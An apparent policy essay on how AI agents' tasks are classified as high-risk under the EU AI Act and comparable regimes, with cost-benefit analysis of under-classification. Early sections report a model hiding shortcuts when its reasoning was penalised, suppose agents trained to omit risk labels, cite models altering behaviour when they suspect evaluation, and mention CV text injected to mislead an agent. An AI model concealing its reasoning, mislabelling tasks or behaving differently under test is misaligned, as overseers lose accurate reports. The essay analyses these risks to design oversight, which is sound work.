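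The model was not taking fewer shortcuts. According to Google's safety report on the model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of its solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts.

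As a rough illustration, if the 26% increase applied to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would become 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would fall from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned ones would conclude that the model's behaviour had improved.

Training could also teach an agent to stop labelling tasks as high-risk. Suppose a vendor trains its office agent on completed tasks and customer ratings. If the agent is asked to rank job applicants and labels the task "recruitment, high-risk", it has to stop and wait for approval, so it scores worse than if it had written "email administration" and finished. Training would then favour versions of the agent that leave out the high-risk label and still rank the applicants. This could happen without the vendor intending it, just as Google didn't intend to penalise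 the reasoning.

The analogy is limited because Google's figures come from one small run that was not part of any production model, and they concern free-form reasoning. A self-label would probably be a required field, which an agent can't silently omit but can fill in wrongly. The penalty in Google's run also applied directly to the text. A vendor can avoid that by not scoring the label, but the label would still indirectly reduce the agent's reward if it stopped the agent from finishing.

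One remedy is to give the agent full credit for stopping when it correctly labels a task as high-risk. This requires the vendor to have training tasks whose correct category somebody else has already established, and no official catalogue of such examples exists for the Act. Another remedy is to have the agent continue in a simulated copy of the task during training, so that labelling a task never prevents the agent from completing it. Neither remedy seems to have been tested on legal labels.

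### Testing an agent that suspects a test

Before release, a vendor could test how accurately its agent labels sample tasks, but the results would be hard to interpret if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

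The model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower figure from Anthropic's audits of the same model. Investigators examined the model's internal states, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

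An agent may label its own tasks carefully when it suspects a test and less carefully when handling a real mailbox. Good test results would then overstate its reliability. Poor results would still be informative, because an agent that fails to recognise a recruitment task when it may be under examination is unlikely to do better in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

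Alignment tests often contain an obvious temptation, so a dull office task might arouse less suspicion than the 96% figure implies. Real work would provide better evidence. A company could take a random sample of finished tasks each month, have someone who hasn't seen the agent's labels assign categories from the logs, and compare the two. It would need to repeat this after each model update. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI paper behind the December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

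### Labels that can only raise the category

A vendor could still use self-labels safely if they could only make the treatment of a task stricter. Somebody else would set a starting category, and the agent could raise it but not lower it. If c₀ is the starting category and cₐ is the agent's label, the category that applies is:

c = max(c₀, cₐ)

A separate check would have to approve any reduction in the task's risk category. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, applies a similar rule between its own stages. The second stage may raise the first stage's risk rating, but it can lower the rating only with a separately validated clearance for that event.

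This rule deals with several of the weaknesses above. If the agent wrongly calls a ranking "email administration", the task keeps its starting category and the company is no worse off than without the label. An employee can't lower the category by claiming to be a doctor or saying that the legal department has approved the task. An applicant can't lower it by hiding text in a CV to convince the agent that it is only filing documents. At worst, such text triggers an unnecessary review.

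The benefit of having the agent label its own tasks depends on whether it catches high-risk tasks that other checks miss. In the assumed workload of 100,000 daily tasks, a separate classifier missed 50 of the 500 high-risk ones. Suppose the agent's labels would identify 60% of high-risk tasks. If its errors were unrelated to the classifier's, the two together would miss 20. If it overlooked the same tasks as the classifier, as might happen when both run on the same model, they would still miss all 50. If the agent also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless tasks as high-risk, reviewers would get about 1,000 extra cases a day, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each.

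The rule's effect also depends on the category in which tasks start. If the vendor's documents exclude recruitment and every task starts in the lowest category, the rule protects applicants only when the agent or another check flags the task as higher-risk. If every task involving the HR system starts as high-risk, someone has to approve a lower category for each holiday request. The agent can help by pointing to evidence for the lower category, such as a form that contains dates and no assessment of anyone. The checker should look at the form itself, since the agent's account of it may contain the mistake the check is meant to catch.

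The rule doesn't remove the training problem, and may even make it worse. Because a high-risk label can only delay tasks under the rule, an agent trained to finish them has an incentive not to flag them. A vendor would therefore have to check a sample of the tasks the agent didn't flag. A drop in warnings could mean that staff had stopped giving the agent regulated work, or that the agent had stopped flagging it.

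## When does a public authority make or overturn the classification?

In the EU, a public authority normally gets involved only after a provider has classified its system and put it on sale. The authority can then reopen the classification, but the AI Act's special procedure for this doesn't clearly cover a vendor that has excluded high-risk uses from its agent's purpose. Elsewhere, authorities sometimes decide earlier. South Korea lets companies ask a ministry about a system's classification before launch, and Utah approved a fixed set of tasks for a prescribing AI before it was used with patients.

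### How an authority reopens a classification

A market surveillance authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system is high-risk, although its provider exempted it under the Article 6(3) filter, must evaluate the system against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, *Article 80*). The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but ignoring them is riskier for a provider than that status suggests, because Article 80 makes them part of the evaluation.

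If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring it into compliance and can set a deadline. If customers use the system outside the authority's territory, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The provider has to correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, so a finding in Portugal can change the product for a customer in Finland. A provider that misses the deadline faces fines, and the authority can take provisional measures under Article 79, such as restricting sales.

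A provider that misclassified its system gets a chance to correct the mistake before any fine, unless the authority establishes that the provider did it "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. An email proposing to rename candidate ranking "inbox triage" to avoid testing would be strong evidence of that motive, while a thin written assessment might only show carelessness.

The Article 80 procedure has a gap for general-purpose agents. Its first paragraph covers systems that the provider classified as non-high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)". A vendor whose documents exclude recruitment has not used Article 6(3), because it concluded that its agent's purpose includes no use listed in Annex III. Read literally, Article 80 doesn't apply to that vendor. The article's title refers more broadly to classification "in application of Annex III", but a title is weak support for a fine.

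The authority could still use its ordinary powers to check whether the vendor has sold an untested high-risk system, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines it supervises the provider's whole assessment of intended purpose. But it would have to find the agent first. Article 80 directs authorities to the EU database of registered systems, and this vendor had no reason to register.

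Article 80 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Union's *Article 80* page, but it has no effect for now because the high-risk rules were postponed. A Council of the EU working paper on the proposed delay explained that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so authorities have nothing to reclassify.

### What evidence can the authority demand?

If the provider relied on the filter, the authority can start with the provider's written assessment, which the European Commission wants providers to be able to hand over at any time. Otherwise the authority may have to work out the agent's purpose from manuals, contracts and advertising.

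The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also lets authorities demand technical information, inspect premises and buy product samples under a cover identity. An inspector could get an ordinary licence for the agent, fill a mailbox with invented job applications and ask the agent to clear the backlog. This would show whether the agent ranks people without being asked to, and the inspector wouldn't need the vendor's cooperation. But it would not settle the classification, because under the draft guidelines a consistent exclusion could still hold even if the agent ignored it.

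The Commission's AI Office has further powers over the systems it supervises. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it can question staff during an inspection and order a company to give access to its system, explain it, and keep relevant data. The power to have data kept is especially useful for agents, because the Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems. But if a vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, an order to keep them can save only the most recent month and whatever follows, so the record of the ranking that prompted a complaint may already be gone.

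### Which authority would examine the job applications?

National authorities supervise most AI systems. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 75 has given the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, and for systems made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model. Its responsibility for the latter includes AI used in employment, but not AI related to products under Annex I, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or certain systems provided by police, border and financial bodies.

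For the 400-person company whose agent sorted 120 applications, the answer depends on who built the agent.

| Agent the company uses | Authority supervising the vendor | Authority supervising the company as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Built by the maker of the model | AI Office | National authority |
| Built by a vendor on someone else's model | National authority | National authority |
| Part of a very large online platform | AI Office | National authority |

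The national authority still supervises the company because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. In the first case, the AI Office would examine whether the vendor should have classified the agent as high-risk, while a national body would examine how the company used it. If the agent's answers about drug doses brought it under medical device law, a national authority would also handle the medical device issues, even if the same vendor had made both the model and the agent.

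Article 25 makes it harder to tell which authority is competent. Suppose a vendor built the agent on its own model and ruled out recruitment, but a company used it for recruitment anyway and so became the provider. The vendor still developed both the model and the system, so on the literal wording the AI Office might supervise the company as the new provider. It makes more sense for the national authority to supervise the company, because central supervision is meant for a business that controls both the model and the system, and this company controls neither. The amendments don't address this situation. The authorities might have to decide who the provider is before they know which of them is competent to decide it.

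A national authority that suspects a vendor supervised by the AI Office can send the Office a reasoned request setting out the facts and the provisions it thinks the vendor has breached. The Office then has up to four months to announce whether it will act. The request must go through the member state's single point of contact, but only eight member states had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in August by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. More may have done so since.

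Individuals can complain directly to the AI Office about the systems it supervises. A rejected applicant could do so, but would first have to find out that an agent had ranked the applications.

### How the AI Office would run a case

The AI Office must send a company preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the Act. The company can respond by offering commitments, and if the AI Office makes them binding, breaking them is itself an offence.

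Vendor commitments may prove to be the AI Office's most useful tool for general-purpose agents. A vendor whose documentation excludes recruitment could commit to making its agent refuse recruitment tasks, or to checking a monthly sample of logs for them. The AI Office must also publish the main content of its decisions, so other vendors would learn what it expects.

The Commission is still settling the details of the procedure. On 12 October 2026 it opened a four-week consultation on a draft implementing regulation, described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Under the draft, companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The AI Office normally has five years to impose a fine, but six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission planned to adopt the regulation before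 the end of 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, broadly supported the rules on file access and limitation periods. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš asked for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information, and for equal procedural treatment on time limits. The first request bears directly on classification because the vendor's customers hold much of the best evidence of what an agent really does, and they may hesitate to hand over logs about a supplier they depend on.

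The AI Office probably could not examine many agents. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Questioning a provider about its documentation is rather different from finding out whether an office agent has been doing recruitment.

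### Can a company ask first?

A provider in the EU that is unsure about its system can ask the AI Act Service Desk or a national authority, but the European Commission's draft does not make the answers binding. A provider can also apply to a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before sale. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by August 2027.

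South Korea's procedure is more direct. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" AI, a category roughly equivalent to the EU's "high-risk" AI. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, companies must review whether their AI is high-impact before offering it, and may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the answer.

In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column for the news site iNews24, Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at Hwawoo, explains that a company first checks whether it uses the AI in an area listed in the law, such as hiring, lending or healthcare. The area depends on what the company uses the AI for, not on its industry, so a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is in the hiring area. The company then considers how serious the effects could be, including how often harm might occur, what a malfunction would do and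 how much people actually intervene.

In Lee's example, an AI that corrects typing errors in CVs and one that ranks applicants are both used in hiring, but only the second in effect decides who is rejected. A manager's signature makes little difference if the manager just copies the ranking. Korea therefore considers human involvement when deciding whether a system is high-impact, whereas under the EU's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot remove a use from the Annex III list.

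To ask for confirmation, a company submits a description of its product and an outline of the training data. The draft enforcement decree set a 30-day deadline for an answer, according to the Asia Business Daily. Lee warns that an answer can take a long time and that the ministry can extend the deadline, so companies should allow for the wait in their launch plans.

Asking the ministry to confirm the classification works for a product that only ranks applicants. But the vendor of an office agent would have to describe contracts, calendars, mailboxes and anything else its customers might connect. The ministry could confirm that ranking applicants is high-impact, which the vendor probably already knew, but it could not predict whether a manager's request to clear a mailbox would lead the agent to rank applicants.

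### How much do Korean companies use it?

The ministry does not seem to have published the number of confirmation requests. The nearest figures come from its help desk, which had received 461 online consultations by September 2026. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported that 212 of these concerned transparency duties. The help desk gives free advice but doesn't rule on whether a system is high-impact, so the figures are evidence that companies are uncertain but don't measure how often the ministry has made a decision.

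Companies also have little reason to hurry, even though the duties already apply. The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

The ministry has begun revising the criteria in its guideline on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). 최 (2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* that all eight employees working on high-impact AI at the National Information Society Agency, which supports the system, also have other duties. The agency's head told lawmakers that it would consider adding staff.

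김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that in November Kang Ji-won, of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the lack of adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI acts by itself and causes an accident.

*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists several amendments to the AI Basic Act that Korean lawmakers have proposed. One bill would let the state designate models as high-risk if they could seriously threaten national security or public safety, without waiting for a company to ask. Another would make companies set the limits of an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The second suits agents better, because an authority can check a list of permissions without predicting every task. The list would still not specify what an agent with access to an HR system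 does there.

### Utah's short list of treatments

Utah approved the specific tasks an AI may perform in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. The AI, from the company Nolla Health, issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and human review loosens in stages.

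| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The state knew the condition and the possible treatments, so it could judge this AI's risks beforehand, and nobody has to classify anything while the AI is working. If a patient asks about depression, the AI may misunderstand, but it has no authority to prescribe an antidepressant.

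The stages also let the physician gather evidence before review becomes less strict, though 100 patients are enough to reveal only fairly common errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, a physician who recognised every mistake would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients and a 92% chance among the first 500. The physician would therefore often discover rarer errors only in the second stage, after the patient already had the prescription.

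An office agent could follow the same approach for a task it repeats often, such as matching invoices to orders. Recruitment is harder because a company that fills 20 vacancies a year would need five years to fill 100, and the vendor would probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then. The vendor could combine results from many customers, but a way of ranking applicants that works for warehouse staff may fail for nurses.

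### What a ruling can settle for an agent

No authority could rule on an agent's tasks one at a time. The assumed workload is 100,000 tasks a day, of which 500 are high-risk. If a ministry took 30 days to answer a question about each high-risk task, it would have 15,000 open cases from a single provider, and someone would first have to identify those 500 tasks each day.

An authority can usefully rule on types of task. It could decide that comparing named applicants for a vacancy is recruitment, even if the user only asked the agent to tidy a mailbox. It could also decide that filing applications by vacancy is not recruitment, as long as the agent doesn't assess anybody. Such rulings should describe what the agent does, because the wording of a request is easy to change and often vague.

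Providers could also copy published rulings into their exclusions, and developers could use them to test runtime classifiers or train agents to label their own work. The European Commission expects the AI Office to keep collecting practical examples from companies and authorities. If the Office published a classification for each example, with reasons, the collection could become the official catalogue that is currently missing.

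Even after an authority has ruled, someone would still have to notice which ruling applies. An agent cleared to file applications might start flagging the strongest candidates, which the authority has not cleared, and the authority won't be watching when that happens. A ruling can also become outdated when a vendor gives the agent new tools or a longer memory, so it should list the tools and permissions it is based on and lapse when they change.

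## Who gains from a wrong classification, and how often does it happen?

Providers and deployers usually save money when a task is classified too low, and they make most of the classification decisions. Some firms make the opposite mistake and give up lawful, useful work to avoid coming under the rules. Nobody seems to have measured how often either mistake happens with agents, and the EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The best evidence comes from other rules that rely on self-assessment. Most studies of those rules can measure how often paperwork is missing but can't distinguish firms that evaded the rule from firms that misread it.

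### Who pays for each mistake?

There seem to be no surveys of the parties' interests in how AI agents' tasks are classified, but those interests can be inferred fairly directly from whom each error harms.

| Party | What it wants | Cost of too low a category | Cost of too high a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Sales without the high-risk duties | Perhaps a fine, years later | Testing, documentation, lost sales |
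| Deployer | Fast work | Perhaps a fine or a lawsuit | Delay, or a use it has to give up |
| Employee | A finished job | Usually nothing | The task stops today |
| Vendor of a runtime classifier | Customers who leave it switched on | Usually nothing | Complaints about interruptions |

For all four, too high a category causes problems immediately, while too low a category causes them later, if at all. The people most harmed by too low a category also have no part in the decision. If an agent ranks 120 applicants under the label "email administration", the applicants bear most of the harm and probably never hear about it. But a recruiter whom a classifier wrongly stops from filing applications by vacancy complains the same afternoon. A vendor that adjusts its classifier in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it, even if nobody at the company wants to evade the Act. Training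 that rewards finished tasks can also bias an agent's own labels toward lower categories.

Interests also differ within a company. The HR manager loses time if the agent stops, but the legal department gets the blame if the agent should have stopped and didn't. A company whose lawyers approve each new use will probably make different mistakes from one that leaves the choice to the manager.

A few businesses gain from strict classification. Auditors and compliance consultants get more work, and a provider that has already put a recruiting product through the high-risk procedure would like its cheaper, general-purpose competitors to face the same costs.

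### When does it pay to under-classify?

Consider a firm that cares only about money. Let C be the cost of meeting the high-risk duties, F the fine for not meeting them, and p the chance that an authority catches the firm and fines it. The firm saves money by choosing too low a category when:

C > p × F

The break-even chance of being caught is therefore C divided by F. It is reasonable to assume a C of €300,000. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) cites a study, done to support the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, that put the first-year cost for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees. The paper comes from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit that helps companies comply with the Act. The study's estimate predates the final law, and compliance could cost much more for an agent with several listed uses.

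The maximum fine depends on the firm's size. Article 99, on the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* page, sets it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. The EU's 2026 amendments extended the lower ceiling to small mid-caps. A Council of the EU paper gives the proposed definition of a small mid-cap as a firm with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

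| Firm | Maximum fine | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Large, turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | 0.5% |
| Large, turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | 2% |
| Small mid-cap, turnover of €150 million | €4.5 million | about 7% |
| Small or mid-cap, turnover of €33 million | about €1 million | 30% |
| Small, turnover of €10 million | €300,000 | 100% |

The amendment makes a large difference to the 400-person company, which could become a provider by using its agent for recruitment. Suppose its turnover is €40 million. Under the original Act, its maximum fine was €15 million, so compliance was cheaper once the chance of being caught reached 2%. The maximum is now €1.2 million, and the chance would have to reach 25%. Lawmakers had good reason not to threaten a mid-sized firm with a fine of more than a third of its turnover, but the lower maximum is a much weaker deterrent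 unless authorities catch such firms far more often than large ones.

These are also maximum fines. If authorities typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the 2% in the second row would become 20%, and the 7% in the third row would become about 67%. In the last two rows, compliance would cost more than the fine, so even certain detection would not deter those firms.

But a firm that is caught must still comply to keep selling the product, so evasion may only postpone the cost. If the firm pays both F and C when caught, the break-even chance of being caught is C / (F + C). That barely changes the 2% but lowers the 30% to about 23%. Article 80 helps the firm, because a provider that wrongly claimed the filter usually gets a chance to correct its mistake before any fine.

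The firm can also stop using the agent for regulated work, which costs it only the value of the agent's work, V. Suppose the 400-person company fills 20 vacancies a year, the agent saves ten hours on each, and an hour of a recruiter's time costs €40. V is then €8,000 a year. The company would never spend €300,000 on compliance to save €8,000, so it must choose between stopping and carrying on without complying. Carrying on pays only if the expected fine, p × F, is below €8,000 a year. With a maximum fine of €1.2 million, the chance of being caught would have to be below about 0.7% a year.

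An occasional user is therefore much easier to deter than the break-even table suggests. The table fits vendors better, at least those that earn millions from recruitment customers and would lose more by dropping them than they would spend on complying.

### What the formula leaves out

Lawsuits can cost more than fines. A rejected applicant who learns that an untested agent ranked the applications may bring a discrimination claim, and the missing test results would make it harder to defend against the claim. Bad publicity can also hurt a vendor whose customers are banks or hospitals, whatever the authority does.

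Buyers may be the strongest influence on a specialised product. If a large employer will not buy a recruiting tool without an EU declaration of conformity, the vendor has to comply even if p is zero. The same employer probably won't ask for one when it buys an office assistant, since it isn't thinking about recruitment. Buyers' demands therefore have the least effect on the general-purpose agents whose classification is most doubtful.

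When setting the fine, an authority must also consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, what the firm gained from it, and whether the firm reported it. Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A firm that deliberately chose the wrong category should expect a larger fine (F) than one that misread Annex III, provided the authority can tell the two cases apart.

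Finally, the formula assumes that the firm knows its system is high-risk. Let r be the probability, in the view of the firm's lawyers, that a court would agree. The firm then saves money by under-classifying when:

C > r × p × F

With r at 50%, the break-even chance of being caught doubles, from 2% to 4% for a €15 million fine and from 30% to 60% for a €1 million fine. Unclear rules therefore weaken deterrence even for a firm that understands them. They also give a firm that wants to evade the rules a plausible excuse, which makes it hard to tell deliberate evasion from honest error in the evidence.

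### Useful work that firms give up

Caution can go too far even when a law is not enforced. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York City employers had avoided AI hiring tools altogether after the city began requiring yearly audits of them, although the city was not enforcing the law. Without audits, nobody can tell whether this helped applicants because the tools were biased or hurt them because the tools were fairer than the recruiters who replaced them.

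Honest confusion can produce the same result. In *Self-Service or Not?*, researchers watched 11 employees of a very large company classify their own AI systems with a web tool. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for, and so misclassified it. Watching them let the researchers see the reason for the mistake, which few studies can do. The design is poorly suited to finding evasion, though, because few people would cheat with two researchers on the call.

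Language models can also assign too high a risk category. For its 2026 study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe had five models vote on the category of startups' products. The vote put 49 of 270 low-risk startups in the high-risk category and missed none of the 142 high-risk ones. The human reviewers who decided the right answers had seen the models' labels first and may have followed some of them, which makes the absence of misses weaker evidence of accuracy.

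For an office agent, over-classification mostly means blocked tasks. If the provider blocks everything a runtime classifier flags, its customers lose the harmless work flagged by mistake, and employees may move that work to a personal account on another service, where their employer keeps no logs.

### New York City: few audits, and no way to tell why

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it each year for differences by race and sex, and must publish the results and notify applicants. As with the AI Act, the regulated party first decides whether the law covers its system.

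In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and examined 391 employers. They found that only 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. There are at least seven reasons why an investigator might find nothing, so the data don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

| Possible reason | Would it be evasion? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
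| It has not heard of the law | No, but probably a breach |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it doesn't believe this |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Probably not |
| It has an audit and withholds it to limit legal risk | Yes |
| It notifies applicants by email or post | No, the law allows this |
| It has posted the documents where few people will find them | Possibly |

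The paper calls this situation "null compliance", meaning that a researcher can measure how many employers comply but not how many fail to. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 116 published audits up to early November 2024 and also describe extensive difficulty identifying them, so the students may have missed some.

The third reason in the table is the most relevant to agents. The city's rules cover software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, meaning the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. An employer whose agent sorted applicants into "interview", "perhaps" and "reject" could say that the sorting was only one factor among several, and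 an outsider would struggle to disprove it. The Commission's draft guidelines rule out this argument in the EU, but they leave a provider similar freedom in describing its product.

Employers also have a reason to avoid finding out how their tools perform, because an audit that reveals a large gap between groups could help someone sue. *Null Compliance* notes that such a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalties, which it puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. In the formula, publishing an audit adds this legal exposure to C. Nearly all the published audits reported that the less-selected group's selection rate was more than 0.8 times the most-selected group's, which is the rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have kept them private, but vendors may also have adjusted their tools to stay above the threshold, and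 we can't tell which from the published audits.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit criticised the handling of complaints and found inaccurate compliance reviews. According to *Local Law 144 statistics*, from the vendor site AI Audits USA, the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group.

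If the city's one finding was among those 17, it noticed about 6% of the problems at the companies it examined. At the theoretical maximum penalty, that makes the expected cost of a violation about $32,000 a year for a company under examination, and much less for one the city never examines. The 6% figure is useful evidence about p, which is usually the hardest part of the formula to estimate. It doesn't show motive, because an auditor who finds a missing notice doesn't learn why it is missing.

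The city has since committed to more proactive enforcement. It has a similar problem with its own software, because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a separate state audit of this practice.

### US federal agencies: exemptions on the record

The US federal government also lets agencies classify their own AI, but it presumes that some uses belong in the higher category. *Memo 25-21*, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects when deployed. Agencies must treat certain uses, including screening job applicants, as high-impact unless they determine otherwise.

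GovExec (2026) reported that agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact in the public 2025 inventory, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), which rebuilt the data from the agencies' reports, counts another 110 that agencies marked as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact.

Agencies therefore exempted at least about a fifth of the uses they recognised as falling under a presumption. There were at most 555 such uses (the 445 plus the 110), and fewer if some of the 445 were not on the presumed list. The share doesn't include any use that an agency failed to recognise as presumed.

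Some exemptions may be proper. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* advises that human oversight does not by itself exempt a use of AI, but that independent review can, because the person who reviews and adopts the output then supplies the justification for the decision. The distinction is sensible, but applying it depends on whether a busy official evaluates each candidate or just signs the agent's list, and the agency that wants the exemption is also the one describing what its officials do.

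Agencies don't sell the software, so their motive differs from that of companies. An exemption lets them skip the minimum practices, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report every high-impact use individually. The high count of such uses at Veterans Affairs might reflect a lot of medical work or a cautious legal department. One of them is a call-centre voicebot, which another agency might well have put in the lower category.

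The inventory doesn't show whether an exemption was evasion or honest judgement either, but a reviewer could find out by asking for the reasons behind the 110 exempted uses and checking them against what officials do with the outputs. Nobody can do this with a New York employer that has published nothing, or with an EU vendor that excluded recruitment from its agent's purpose and so had nothing to register.

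### How many systems are honestly unclear?

A provider that misclassifies a system isn't necessarily evading the rules if independent experts can't classify it either. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) reviewed more than 100 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not settle the other 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The white paper groups the unclear cases under critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, so recruitment was already among the difficult areas in 2023.

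The reviewers worked from drafts of the Act that predated the Article 6(3) filter. In its notes on the *Risk Classification Database*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe says that missing details about some systems also contributed to the unclear results. The 40% figure therefore reflects both ambiguous law and incomplete descriptions. It is still good evidence that many doubtful classifications have causes other than evasion, because the reviewers had no compliance costs of their own to avoid.

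The institute's 2026 study assessed 628 German AI startups under the final Act. The reviewers could not classify 69 (11%), and put 142 of the remaining 559 (25%) in the high-risk category. The lower share of unclear cases may reflect a clearer final law, but the two samples are too different to tell. In one unresolved case, a system tracked people's movements on video for both sports clubs and medical clinics, and its public description left unclear whether it could also identify them.

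The institute compares its 25% with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the estimate does not hold for German startups. The comparison is misleading because the Commission was counting applications, while the institute counted startups and gave each one the category of its riskiest product. The startups had 2,451 use cases, or about four each. If only 7% of use cases were high-risk and they were spread at random, about a quarter of startups would have at least one. But a startup's products tend to resemble each other, so the share is probably above 7%, though it could easily lie within the Commission's range.

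In the 2026 study, the median startup in each risk group had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total. Compliance costs of €300,000 would take 12% to 21% of that, so small providers have a strong reason to hope their product is low-risk and to read an ambiguous entry that way.

*Self-Service or Not?* adds evidence from people classifying systems they knew well. Of the 67 employees who used its tool without an observer, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. In the observed sessions, people often struggled to classify a system with confidence if it had a broad range of functions or was still under development. Both traits apply to a general-purpose agent, which has a broader range of functions than any other office software and gains more as its vendor adds them.

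### Relabelled goods at the Chinese border

Customs data provide the clearest measurement of deliberate misclassification. An importer declares the category of its goods, the category determines the tax, and similar goods can be taxed at very different rates. A provider choosing a risk category is in much the same position.

In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2004) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The two figures would roughly match if everyone reported honestly. Fisman and Wei called the shortfall in China's figures the evasion gap, and found that a tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with 3% more evasion.

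The gap for a product was also larger when similar products were taxed less. This suggests that importers were declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes, as well as understating their value. In their 2001 working paper, Fisman and Wei found that the pattern was even stronger in quantities than in values, and that evasion responded more strongly where taxes were already high.

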